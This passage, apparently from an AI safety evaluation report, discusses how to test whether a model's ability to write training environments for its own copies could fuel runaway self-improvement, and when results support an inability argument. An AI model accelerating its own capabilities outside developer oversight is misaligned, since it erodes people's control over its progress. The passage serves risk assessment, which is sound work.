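The result would support an inability argument if the model's environments taught its copies hardly more than the existing environments did, despite a serious effort to get good ones. It would support a narrower argument, against runaway improvement only, if the gains shrank quickly from round to round and using a model that was better at writing environments barely slowed the decline. The company would still have to assess this feedback loop together with the one that runs through research, because two loops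 that are each too weak to sustain an acceleration alone can sustain one together.

The argument would fail if the model's environments were at least as good as the experts', the gains held steady or grew over successive rounds, and the same model still failed the company's tests of research ability. If the model matched the experts in the first round but the gains then shrank, its developer would save money and might progress faster for a while. That would be a reason to watch the rate of progress closely, but not evidence of a runaway. These conclusions would apply only to the model tested, so the company would have to repeat the test whenever it adopted a new model or a better way of filtering environments.
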